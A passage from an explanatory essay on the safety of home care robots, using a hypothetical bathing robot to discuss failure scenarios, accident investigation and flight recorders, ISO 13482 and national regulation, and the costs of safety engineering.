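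A technician doing routine maintenance might replace the pad on the supporting arm with an approved one that is two centimeters thinner. The backup calculates the height of the woman's mouth from the arm's joints, so with the thinner pad her mouth is two centimeters lower than calculated. The backup needs at least five centimeters to catch her in time, but its six-centimeter limit now leaves only four.

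Handovers between human caregivers and the robot can fail because the caregivers keep their records on paper. Suppose a morning aide gives a woman the new blood pressure tablet her doctor prescribed, at the right time, and notes it on a chart in the kitchen. An hour later, the robot, which has no record of the tablet, runs her usual hot bath, even though the tablet has made her more likely to faint. The doctor, the aide and the robot have all done what they were supposed to do. To prevent this, the robot's checklist needs to include a question about new medicines, and a reliable person needs to answer it.

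### The user is part of the system

Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. When a real plane stops, pilots feel its nose dip slightly. The simulator left out this dip, so pilots kept pressing the pedals. The best solution was to add the dip to the software, rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals. Similarly, if a bather keeps pushing down on the robot's arm, she may have nothing else to push against, and a grab rail would help her more than a warning not to push.

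People can also give a robot instructions that prevent it from protecting them. Menon and Holthaus point out that users of Care-O-bot can define new behaviors for it. A user might tell it to stay in another room, where it couldn't see her fall. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) uses STPA to look for such human errors in advance, for example when a robot hands a patient medicine.

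Many assistive robots rely on the user to act on their warnings. Care-O-bot, for example, is designed to tell users when they have left the oven on but not to turn it off, so the oven stays on if they ignore the warning. Its designers chose this because they want people to keep doing things for themselves.

Menon and Holthaus argue that people will ignore a robot that has lost its social credibility, meaning how well it follows the social norms of its surroundings. Reminders interrupt people, and users in an earlier study found them irritating when they were repeated often, spoken in a mechanical voice or came at a bad moment. Other research found that people are reluctant to switch off a robot they consider intelligent, but Menon and Holthaus reason that this reluctance disappears if the robot comes to seem like a nagging alarm clock. They also suggest that someone who hears an unexpected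 fire warning may try to fix the robot instead of leaving the house. They base this on a study in which airline pilots checked the settings when their automation behaved unexpectedly.

One proposal is for the robot to track its credibility. When its credibility nears a "disengagement threshold", below which people might stop responding, the robot should delay or soften its routine interruptions. It might wait to offer a drink, or show a message on its screen instead of speaking. It would still interrupt as urgently as necessary about the oven, even though an urgent warning can also reduce its credibility.

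Limiting a robot's reminders is good advice because the important ones then make up a larger share of the total. A robot that gives 20 reminders a day gives about 600 a month. If someone leaves the oven on once a month, only about one reminder in 600 is about the oven. At five reminders a day, it would be about one in 150.

The experimental evidence is less settled. In *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance on robots in social care, Menon says an experiment has demonstrated the link between a robot's credibility, people's engagement with it and its effectiveness at safety tasks. Her coauthor Holthaus, in *How does a robot's social credibility relate to its perceived trustworthiness?* (2021), cites their 2019 experiment only to say that people might see a less credible robot as having less authority when it monitors safety. He adds that it isn't yet clear how to quantify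 social credibility, which makes it hard to say where the threshold lies.

It is also unclear how much manners matter compared with annoyance. One study that Menon and Holthaus cite found that drivers wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning, even though they agreed it would be helpful. People don't expect good manners from a speed warning, so annoyance alone may be enough to make them want to turn it off. If annoyance is the main problem, a robot that rarely raises false alarms may keep people's attention however rude it is.

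Polite behavior can also make a robot dangerous. One of the rules Menon and Holthaus suggest for preserving credibility is that a robot should not follow a person into the bathroom. This rule leaves someone who might faint in the tub without protection where she needs it most.

### Rose's fall

After an accident, somebody has to work out which of these interactions caused it. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) use a fictional case to show how such an investigation might work. Rose lives in a retirement complex with a robot that should call for help if she falls. She climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard, slips, and lies on the floor until a neighbor finds her. The robot has not called anyone, and a paramedic sees it wandering aimlessly.

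The investigators interview Rose, the neighbor, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the complex, and then read the robot's data recorder. For 24 hours, the robot had been losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in Rose's home. Some sensors were also producing errors, almost certainly because the cleaner regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, as the complex required. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection several times, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem.

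The team then uses why-because analysis. Investigators draw a graph of causes and test each link by asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause. They conclude that the robot did not cause Rose's fall. They treat the missing alarm as a second accident, in which four protections failed:

- Rose was too weak to make herself heard by a robot more than two meters away.
- The robot's damaged sensors didn't detect the fall.
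- The motion sensors in her home couldn't reach the robot, because their data went through the hub.
- She had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, which wouldn't have worked anyway, because it also relied on the hub.

Some parts did break in this case, so it isn't a pure example of the kind of accident Leveson describes. But the cleaner did as instructed, and the robot reported its fault as designed, to someone who couldn't fix it.

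The team's most important recommendations, both excellent, are to give the robot a backup connection through the mobile phone network and to have it report lost connections to a maintenance engineer instead of Rose. Two others are weaker. The team wants the cleaner to stop disinfecting the robot, but the complex requires this to control infections, so it would be better to build a robot that tolerates disinfectant. The team also wants the robot to remind Rose about her bracelet every day, which gives her one more interruption to ignore.

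Rose's case illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because the people who invented the accident also invented the evidence. The same research project, RoboTIPS, has since staged accidents with real robots. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one involving a wearable robot. Volunteers played the wearer and the witnesses. Other volunteers interviewed them and studied the robot's data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it. This is a better test because the organizers can compare the investigators' answers with the accident they staged, though it can't show whether a manufacturer would hand over its data after a real death.

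### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield and colleagues call their recorder an "ethical black box" because they think it would be unethical not to have one. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it keeps a timed record of the robot's sensor readings, motor commands and decisions, and overwrites the oldest data. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while those in cars keep as little as 30 seconds. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft standard for ethical black boxes in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The recorders are meant to help explain near misses as well as accidents. By then the project had built and tested several models, including one for a robot called MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

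A 30-second recording would be far too short for a bath. In the accident with the grandson, investigators would need to see that the stop command came from the collision function, or they might blame a frozen program. They would also need to know when someone last updated the software or changed the arm's pad. Saving 100 signals 100 times a second, at four bytes each, would take about 3.5 gigabytes a day, which fits on a cheap memory card. Forces, joint angles and water levels would explain much of what happened without pictures of the woman undressed.

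A recorder is useful only if somebody has the authority to read it. bidt's *Responsible Robotics*, a blog post about the project, notes that a family would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong. Winfield and colleagues want an independent investigator to lead each investigation team, which would include independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a manager from the place where the accident happened, and an engineer from the manufacturer. Aviation investigators keep this work separate from blame and liability so that people speak openly.

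In 2020, Winfield and colleagues knew of no agency that investigated accidents with robots like Rose's. In England, a care home could report an accident to the care regulator or the workplace safety regulator, but the researchers doubted that either had the expertise to investigate it. In a private home, the only option might be to call the manufacturer.

### The record of real accidents

Winfield and colleagues also looked for statistics on robot accidents and found surprisingly few.

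| Record | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace accident database, searched for "robot" | 1984 to about 2020 | 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal |
| US institute for occupational safety | 1992–2015 | 61 deaths |
| Finnish study of industrial robots | 1989–2006 | 25 severe accidents, 3 of them fatal |
| US reports on robotic surgery | 2000–2013 | 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths |

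In the two American workplace counts, the institute found more than twice as many deaths as the database search, in a shorter period, so even fatal accidents are easy to miss. The surgical reports cover more than 1.75 million operations, with about one reported death per 12,000, but the robot didn't necessarily cause those deaths.

The survey includes no accidents with home care robots. The nearest case is a security robot that bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall, and Winfield and colleagues knew about it only because a national newspaper reported it. We can conclude almost nothing from this about how safe home care robots are, because there were very few of them and nobody was responsible for counting their accidents. Human care looks more dangerous partly because its incidents are recorded. England's National Health Service records more than two million safety incidents a year, about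 50,000 of which cause moderate or severe harm or death.

The Finnish study offers the most useful lesson for home robots, although its sample of 25 accidents is small. Only about 20% of the accidents happened while the robot was running automatically without interruption, and many happened while someone was dealing with a problem. They usually resulted from a sequence of events that was hard to foresee. A care robot may therefore be most dangerous after it has stopped, when, for example, a daughter leans over the tub to free her mother from its arm.

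## What do safety standards and the law require?

If the daughter frees her mother too late, a court might have to decide whether the robot was safe enough to sell, and the judge would want to know which rules its maker had followed. Every maker must obey the law, but has to follow a standard only if a law, a contract or a customer requires it. Standards are technical rules that experts from companies, universities and governments agree on.

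In practice, however, a company can hardly refuse certification once its customers or regulators ask for it, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, an American trade association for automation (ZDNet Korea, *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026).

### ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the closest thing to a rulebook for home care robots, ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). The standard applies only to non-medical uses. ISO reviewed it in 2020 and left it unchanged.

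ISO names three types of personal care robot in particular. A mobile servant robot, such as the Stretch 4, moves around and does chores. A physical assistant robot adds to its user's strength, as a motorized frame worn on the legs does. A person carrier robot takes a passenger somewhere, like the autonomous wheelchairs at Narita Airport. A robot that bathes people doesn't fit neatly into any of these types. It comes closest to a physical assistant, but that type adds to the user's strength, and the woman in the bath has little.

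Under ISO 13482, a maker first lists the hazards and estimates the risk from each. The maker then reduces the risks in a fixed order: change the design to remove the hazard, add protection against whatever danger remains, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. For the bath, the three steps might look like this.

| Danger | Safe design | Protection | Information for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
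| Scalding | A mixing valve set to 43°C | A sensor that shuts the tap | "Check the water first" |
| Drowning | A shallow tub and a high-backed seat | A backup for the arm and an automatic drain | "Never leave the bather alone" |
| Crushing | A light, padded arm | A limit on the arm's force | "Keep children out of the room" |

This order suits home care well because a mixing valve protects someone with dementia who has never read the manual, while the warnings in the last column work only if a tired relative remembers them every time.

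One chapter of ISO 13482 covers safety functions, which include stopping the robot, keeping it inside permitted areas, limiting its speed and force, sensing what is around it, and keeping it from tipping over. Another safety function protects against singularities, which are arm positions where a small movement of the hand can force a joint to swing very fast. Each safety function must have a required performance level, on the scale from a to e. In the draft of the next edition, the maker determines this level from how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether the person could avoid it.

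The woman in the bath could die, and she can't get out of the way, so the general method in ISO 13849-1 gives a required performance level of d or e, depending on how much of the time she is exposed to the danger.

Nearly all of these safety functions stop or restrain the robot. Neither the 2014 edition nor the draft of the next one has a heading in this chapter about continuing to hold a person up. Every maker has to do a risk assessment, and a careful one would still show that she needs continued support. But a maker who treated the headings as a checklist could tick off every one and still build an arm that freezes while she slides underwater.

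The 2014 edition also had incomplete numbers for the people most likely to use these robots. ISO wrote in the introduction that future editions might include more complete numbers for groups such as children, older people and pregnant women.

### What the next edition changes

ISO has been preparing a second edition for several years and registered the final draft for formal approval on July 24, 2025. In mid-June 2026, ISO's listing, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, showed that the draft was still awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition remained in force. A catalog entry for the European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), gave a publication date of March 22, 2026, but still listed the status as "not published".

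Intertek, the testing company that published *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026". This shows that the industry expects a new edition, but it doesn't prove that the edition has been published, so a maker should check the date on any certificate that mentions it.

The main changes appear in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft that national standards bodies voted on between August and November 2024, so the final text may differ in detail. The new edition covers service robots in general, at work as well as at home. It adds rules on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use elevators, and has a full chapter on wearable robots.

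That chapter has a section on damage from cleaning and disinfection. Such damage probably affected the sensors of Rose's robot in the fictional accident, but her robot wasn't wearable. The headings of the chapter that applies to all robots mention durability only in general terms.

ISO also removed the sections on person carrier robots, and the draft sets no requirements for transporting people. It is unclear whether lifting a woman half a meter over the rim of a tub counts as transport. Her robot's maker could argue that it doesn't, because she never leaves the bathroom. If a regulator disagreed, ISO 13482 would cover the arm while it washes her but not while it lifts her in and out, when a failure is hardest to handle.

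Under a footnote in the draft, designers who use existing data on body sizes and on how fast people approach a machine have to consider whether the data suit the robot's intended users, especially older people and children. The warning is fair, but the missing data on these groups would help designers more.

### When a bath counts as medical care

Neither edition covers robots that are medical devices. In most countries, whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker states, so two identical robots can fall under different rules. The EU's Medical Device Regulation includes products meant to alleviate or compensate for an injury or disability. A robot advertised as offering "a relaxing bath without the effort" may be a household machine, but the same robot advertised for patients who can't sit up after a stroke is probably a medical device.

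The 2024 draft applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one is within its scope, so a robot that folds laundry and bathes patients may have to meet both sets of rules.

A joint group of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops separate standards for medical robots. The basic standard for electrical medical equipment, IEC 60601-1, requires makers to identify a device's "essential performance", meaning the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. For a ventilator, that is delivering air, and for the bathing robot it would be keeping the woman's face above the water. The standard also requires the device to stay safe when any single part fails.

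This is much closer to what she needs than a list of ways to stop. A maker who wants to sell a bathing robot as an ordinary household machine should still adopt the idea.

A maker may be tempted to describe a home care robot as a household machine to avoid medical rules. That would be reasonable for a robot that rinses the back of someone who can sit and stand alone. But if the robot supports people who would drown without it, how strictly it is checked shouldn't depend on how the maker advertises it.

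### What Jae-Seong Lee thinks is missing

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the new edition avoids the hardest problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety isn't a fixed property of a machine, because the robot and the person keep changing each other's behavior. For example, a bather who trusts the robot's arm to stay steady may stop bracing herself against the tub. The arm then carries more of her weight, and she is less likely to catch herself if it fails.

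Lee says ISO 13482 acknowledges hazards like this but sets no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for them. He also asks whose way of walking, and whose idea of acceptable risk, the committee treats as normal. Older people are often the intended users of these robots, but Lee says they aren't systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

In 2020, ISO published a companion report to ISO 13482, its safety standard for personal care robots, with safety tests for these robots. But the manufacturer decides which tests to do and how demanding to make them, based on its own risk assessment. If it never considers that someone might fall asleep in the bath, it won't test for that.

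Lee's complaint about enforcement is really aimed at governments. A standards committee can't fine anyone or take a robot off the market.

Lee's claim about who writes the rules is better supported. The *Annual Report 2025* from the robotics committee of NSAI, the Irish standards body, lists 27 member organizations, including robot makers, universities and a workplace safety authority, but no group that represents older or disabled people. This is only modest evidence for his claim, because the committee is small, national and mainly concerned with factory robots. Members of the public would probably support him. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to improve people's wellbeing, participants wanted makers to test robots on a wide range of people.

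The same study found that the 2014 edition doesn't seem to address psychological and emotional safety, but the 2024 draft has a section on mental stress. Such stress matters in a bath because a frightened person may grab the arm or try to climb out.

Before Lee's interview, the committee had already given more practical reasons for revising the standard. According to BSI's *Robotics*, the British standards body's page on the project, people had little experience of using service robots in 2014, so the first edition did not account enough for the differences between types of robot. Several manufacturers have since gone through certification, and the committee planned to draw on what those manufacturers learned. It also wanted the requirements to match the parts that manufacturers can buy.

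It is reasonable to adapt the rules somewhat to the parts available, because a requirement that no sensor can meet doesn't protect anyone. But if no affordable sensor can reliably detect whether a bather's mouth is above the water, perhaps robots shouldn't yet bathe people in deep water.

Lee rejects making home robots safe by narrowing the conditions they work in. He says a robot that is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults isn't really a home humanoid. This argument is strong for a robot that does every chore in the house, but much weaker for a bathing machine, which can be very useful even if it works only in one room, with one seat and a fixed depth of water. The user is the only part of the system that the maker can't standardize, so Lee's advice matters most there. Engineers should test whether the robot stays safe across all the states its user may be in, including sleepy,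 frightened and weak from an infection.

### Why factory standards don't fill the gap

Industrial robots have stricter and more detailed rules. ISO published a new edition of their main standard, ISO 10218, in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new edition incorporates the requirements for collaborative robots. One part covers the robot itself, and the other covers the finished application, including everything around the robot.

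ISO 10218 excludes consumer and healthcare robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft of rules that industrial and service robots would share, shows why. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace that the public can't freely enter, whereas people of any age or ability may use a service robot. Factory owners can train their workers and send home anyone who is unwell, but people often need a bathing robot because they are unwell. The draft also excludes medical devices, so the shared rules won't settle which safety requirements apply to a bathing robot either.

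Humanoids raise the separate problem of falling. In May 2025, ISO approved work on a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and that they hoped to publish around May 2028. They are setting its scope to avoid overlap with ISO 13482, the service robot standard. A humanoid sold to families would therefore still depend mainly on ISO 13482, even though the work on falling is going into the industrial standard.

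Cutting the power normally makes a machine safe, but it makes a balancing robot dangerous. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap." The researchers built a safety system from certified parts outside the robot. They could evaluate that system with established methods, but not the robot's own reaction to a stop command, so they did not claim to have certified the whole machine.

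The bathing robot has the same gap even if it is an arm bolted to the wall, because the woman lying on it can slip underwater when it stops. Standards writers working on how humanoids should stop safely could address part of this gap if they also covered robots holding loads that mustn't fall.

### European Union

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. NSAI explains that there is no transition period, so makers must follow the old Machinery Directive until the day before. For most machines, the maker assesses the product and declares that it complies. Some machines need approval from a notified body, an independent organization authorized to check them.

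The list of machines that need outside approval now includes those that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" for safety functions. It is debatable whether this covers a neural network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The network's behavior doesn't evolve in the customer's home, but training produced it and an update can change it. A cautious manufacturer would assume it is covered.

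The arm's simple backup program could make approval easier as well as protect the bather. If it uses fixed rules and ordinary sensors to keep her face above the water, the safety function doesn't depend on a learned policy, and the maker has a much better case for declaring compliance itself. That case no longer holds if the program needs a neural network to find her mouth.

Several of the new requirements would help in the bathroom:

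- Losing the connection to a remote control must not create a dangerous situation. This would apply to an operator who disconnects while steering the arm under a bather's shoulders.
- The maker has to identify the software that matters for safety, the installed version, and any changes to it. Investigators would need this to find out whether an update caused an accident.
- When software makes decisions as part of a safety function, the machine has to store data about each decision. This is part of what Winfield and colleagues want from a robot's flight recorder.
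- For a machine whose behavior evolves, the maker has to consider how it will behave after the sale.

An autonomous mobile machine can also have a human supervisor, who receives its alerts and can stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. That works well in a warehouse, but a supervisor responsible for robots in 50 bathrooms would have trouble responding within a minute.

Makers usually show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which the EU officially recognizes as meeting the law's requirements. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 includes an annex that links its contents to the Machinery Regulation for this purpose. Recognition is not guaranteed. According to NSAI, reviewers processed 243 requests concerning harmonised standards between March 2024 and March 2025 and found 198 (81%) non-compliant. If no recognized standard is ready, the maker has to show directly that the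 robot meets the law's general requirements, which is harder and leaves more room for dispute.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which can include AI that performs a safety function in a machine or medical device. Lawmakers have postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recognizing people's emotions, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The later date most likely applies to a bathing robot. A companion robot that judges whether its owner is sad may have to comply eight months earlier.

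Under the AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. A bathing robot that simply stopped moving could leave the person being bathed in danger, so its stop button should keep the arm holding them and open the drain. NSAI adds that the manufacturer of a product takes responsibility for the AI inside it, so a robot company can't blame the supplier of its vision software.

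If the robot is a medical device, the Medical Device Regulation also applies, but it doesn't always require a stricter check before sale. Patient hoists usually belong to the lowest-risk class, in which makers declare compliance themselves. Self-declaration is reasonable for a hoist that has a locked screw and a caregiver at the controls, but it is a poor rule for a robot that does the caregiver's job.

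### United Kingdom

The UK has no clear framework for regulating care robots in people's homes, according to a July 2025 report from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (publicized in Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*). *Who Owns The Robot?* cites Winfield and Studley, who noted a similar gap for private homes in 2023.

The 2025 report covers socially assistive robots, such as ElliQ, and smart speakers. Its nine recommendations include safety standards written for homes, based on models like ISO 13482 but enforced through national law. It also calls for regular testing in varied homes, a national system to track safety problems, and a dedicated regulator.

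British law on machinery, medical devices and general product safety already applies to a robot with strong arms, so the claim that there is "no clear framework" is slightly overstated. But nobody has the job of looking at the robot, the person and the home together. Of the nine recommendations, the proposed tracking system would be the most valuable for a bathing robot, because near misses in private bathrooms would otherwise go unreported.

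### United States, Japan and China

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve household products before they go on sale. Companies have to report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. Relying on these reports may be enough for a laundry robot, but a defect in a bathing robot might kill someone before anyone reports it.

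The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including powered patient lifts, which it describes as machines that move patients from one place to another, "as from a bed to a bath." A robot that lifts patients into a tub would very likely fit that description. These lifts are in the FDA's middle risk class, but most don't need its clearance before sale. A lift controlled by a neural network is different enough from existing ones that the FDA might well ask for more evidence.

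UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025) is also a voluntary American and Canadian standard. It covers the robotic part of a product, while other standards cover the product's other functions. This division is sensible for a robot that is also a bath lift, provided that somebody also tests the two parts together.

Japan has adopted ISO 13482 as a national standard. Under its Consumer Product Safety Act, makers must report serious accidents to the government within ten days of learning about them. Devices with a medical purpose must go through a separate system. The reporting rule is useful, but it can miss deaths in the bath. If a doctor attributes a drowning to heart disease, the maker may never learn that its robot was involved.

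China also regulates medical devices by risk, and devices in the two higher-risk classes must be registered before sale. Under its new humanoid standard, a robot freezes or lowers its arms when something goes wrong. Following that rule literally during a bath would be dangerous.

### Applying the rules to the bathing robot

A company that wants to sell the bathing robot in the EU in the spring of 2027 first has to state what the robot is for. If the robot supports people who can't sit up, it probably compensates for a disability, which makes it a medical device. The company then has to show that the robot's benefits outweigh its risks, that it stays safe when any one part fails, and that the clinical evidence covers people like the robot's users. Because the robot is also a machine, the company should assess it against the more specific machinery requirements too.

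Depending on the robot's class and how much of its safety relies on machine learning, a notified body may check this evidence, or nobody outside the company may check it until something goes wrong. A family can find out by asking which organization issued the certificate, for which model, and for which task. The model and task matter because a certificate for a company's walking aid isn't evidence that its bathing robot is safe.

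Even a company that does all this properly must still settle some questions itself. None of these laws and standards sets a maximum number of deaths per million baths. Force limits for healthy workers don't show how hard a robot arm may pull on the skin of an 85-year-old who has been soaking for ten minutes. The Machinery Regulation's rule on substantial modifications may not apply to a monthly update that the maker planned from the start, because NSAI describes the rule as aimed at changes made by the user.

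The biggest gap is in assessing the bathroom as a whole. In a factory, one part of ISO 10218 covers the complete robot cell, so an engineer has to consider the robot, its tools and its surroundings together. At home, the robot, tub and ceiling hoist may come from three different companies, while a plumber chooses the mixing valve. Each product can meet its own standard, but the family is left to make sure they are safe together, without knowing that this is their job. A maker could close this gap by selling the arm, seat, tub and drain as a single machine, because it would then have to prove that the whole bath is safe.

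## What does this robustness cost, and is it worth paying?

Proving that a whole bath is safe costs money, and home robot companies are trying to keep their prices low. According to Market Business News, 1X advertised NEO in October 2026 at the same price as at its launch a year earlier, $20,000 or $499 a month. The purchase price includes a three-year warranty and premium support, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Renting NEO for three years would cost just under $18,000.

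GigaAI, a Chinese startup, plans to sell the SeeLight S1, a two-armed household robot on wheels, for about $15,000 from June 2027, according to Fast Company. Antena 3's *Roboții umanoizi care fac ouă ochiuri, spală rufe și fac curat*, a Romanian report, says this is half the robot's current cost. A company that has to halve its costs in a year can spend little on a second computer and backup sensors.

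The S1 is also still a prototype. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, report that the first 100 robots had entered household testing by June. They also cite media reports that robot housekeeping services in general often took more than ten minutes to fold one garment. GigaAI planned to launch a smaller S2 in the third quarter and to open the trials to homes with elderly residents.

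At either price, the robot can't bathe anyone. Only NEO's hands are waterproof, and 1X asks owners not to get the rest of it wet, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), says that NEO can lift 68 kilograms, more than many women in their eighties weigh, but can carry only 25. It doesn't mention lifting people.

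Fast Company describes the S1's main protection as freezing the instant it touches a child or a pet. This is an inexpensive way to make a laundry robot safer, because freezing is safe during almost every chore, but a bathing robot needs a more expensive form of protection.

### Where the money goes

The companies' price announcements don't show how much of each price pays for safety. The closest figures come from other industries and suggest that safety parts are cheap compared with proving that they protect people.

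The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but an automatic control program relied on only one at a time. False readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people, and the crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. By not using both sensors together, Boeing had saved the work of comparing their readings, deciding what the program should do if they disagreed, and preparing pilots for that. Likewise, a second water sensor for a bath might cost $50, but it also needs its own power supply and must be added to the backup program and tested before every bath.

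Verifying software is expensive, but it can be affordable for a small program. Engineers have proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, that is $4 million, or $460 a line. The robot's backup program could be much shorter, and the cost of proof is a strong financial reason to keep it simple. The same proof is impossible for the neural network that finds the bather's face, because nobody can write down exactly what every possible face looks like.

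Trials usually cost far more than official fees. In 2010, Josh Makower, a medical device entrepreneur, and his colleagues surveyed more than 200 American device companies. Bringing a moderate-risk product from first idea to Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance cost an average of $31 million, and a high-risk product cost $94 million. These figures are only a rough guide, because they are old and the companies had an interest in making regulation look expensive. The FDA's own fees for the 2026 fiscal year were about $26,000 for a clearance and $579,000 for the approval of a high-risk device.

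A learned policy also needs training data. Antena 3 reports that OneRobotics, a Shenzhen company, won a contract worth 45 million yuan (about $6.6 million) to record household chores, elder care and shop work. The contract pays for training data, and testing costs extra.

Automated cars show how expensive robustness can be. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, its robotaxi company, before it stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024. A bathing robot shouldn't cost nearly as much to develop, because a bathroom is far simpler than a city. But the expensive part of developing either one is making it work when no human is ready to take over.

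Other costs continue for as long as the robot is in use. Brakes wear out, seals leak, and someone has to replace the pad on the supporting arm with one of exactly the right thickness. Remote staff also cost money. Gatsby, a San Francisco startup, charges $150 for a cleaning session in which a person takes over the trickier jobs remotely, according to Fast Company. If a remote employee costs $60,000 a year and works 1,800 hours, having them watch one half-hour bath at a time would cost about $17 per bath, or $3,000 a year for someone who bathes every other day. The employee still couldn't pull the bather out of the water.

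The cost of insurance depends on the death rate. Suppose each death costs the maker $10 million in compensation and legal fees. The fault tree for the bath gives a rate of 5 deaths per 10 million baths, so a robot that gives 180 baths a year should cost about $900 a year to insure. But an insurer wouldn't know the true rate. Even if 1,000 robots bathed people for a year without a death, the true rate could still be almost 1 death per 60,000 baths. To cover that possibility, an insurer would charge $30,000 a year for each robot, which is more than the price of a NEO.

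Safety also limits what the robot can do. SMARTmania points out that if NEO's owners mark the bathroom as off limits, the robot can't clean it. A slow arm gives the backup time to catch a mistake, but it also makes each bath longer while the water cools. The maker can't put a price on these losses, but customers will notice them when they compare the robot with a faster, less safe one.

### The same safety bill for 1,000 and 100,000 robots

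Much of this work costs the same however many robots the maker sells. The figures in the example below are invented, except the $20,000 price, which is NEO's. The maker spends $50 million on software, trials and certification before the first sale, then $5 million a year rechecking the robot after updates. Each robot lasts five years.

| Cost per robot | 1,000 robots | 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
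| Robot without the extra protection | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Backup computer, sensors, brakes and battery | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Share of the $50 million | $50,000 | $500 |
| **Purchase price** | **$74,000** | **$24,500** |
| Maintenance for five years | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Share of rechecking for five years | $25,000 | $250 |
| Insurance for five years | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| **Total over five years** | **$108,500** | **$34,250** |

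With 100,000 robots, safety adds less than a quarter to the purchase price, but with only 1,000 it more than triples the price. 1X reported 10,000 orders in NEO's first five days, and at that volume the price would be $29,000.

A staged release protects people by keeping the first fleet small, but the fixed costs are then spread over fewer robots, so each one costs more. A less careful competitor can skip the trials, sell at $20,000 and reach 100,000 homes first. Public money could help careful companies at this stage, for example by paying for a shared laboratory where every maker tests its robots with the same dummies and tubs. A rule that no company may skip the tests could also help.

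The maker could also sell the same robot for laundry first and spread the cost of its motors and cameras over more customers. That wouldn't spread the cost of the bath trials, though, unless laundry customers paid for safety work they didn't need.

### Why each new ability costs more than the last

The $50 million is for a robot that does one job. If it gains more abilities, the cost of checking it can grow faster than the list of abilities, because the maker also has to check how they affect one another. The number of pairs to check is:

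```
pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

 5 functions:   10 pairs
10 functions:   45 pairs
20 functions:  190 pairs
```

Suppose each pair of functions costs $20,000 to analyze and test. A robot with five functions has 10 pairs, which cost $200,000 to check. A robot with 20 functions has 190 pairs, which cost $3.8 million, or 19 times as much for four times as many functions. If the maker also wants the robot to work with four models of tub instead of one, and has to repeat every check for each model, the total rises to $15.2 million.

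Testing functions in pairs won't find every problem either. The collision function, the backup and the brakes all contributed to the accident with the grandson. Twenty functions can form 1,140 groups of three, so nobody will test them all, and engineers have to use hazard analysis to choose which ones to test.

Added protections also need testing. A second sensor can give readings that conflict with the first, and a backup computer needs a way to take control, which could malfunction while the main computer is working properly. A robot with ten protections may therefore be more dangerous than one with three if the maker can afford to test only three properly.

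When an update changes one of the 20 functions, the maker must recheck how it pairs with each of the other 19, which costs $380,000. One such update a month would cost about $4.6 million a year, nearly all of the $5 million in the example. Keeping the bath software separate from the laundry software would save most of that money.

### Paying to prevent a death

One way to judge the cost of a safety measure is to divide it by the number of deaths the measure prevents. In the bath's fault tree, program hangs would kill 5 bathers per million baths if the robot had no backup, and 0.5 per million with a working backup. Over five years and 900 baths, the backup prevents about 0.004 deaths per robot, or one death for every 247 robots.

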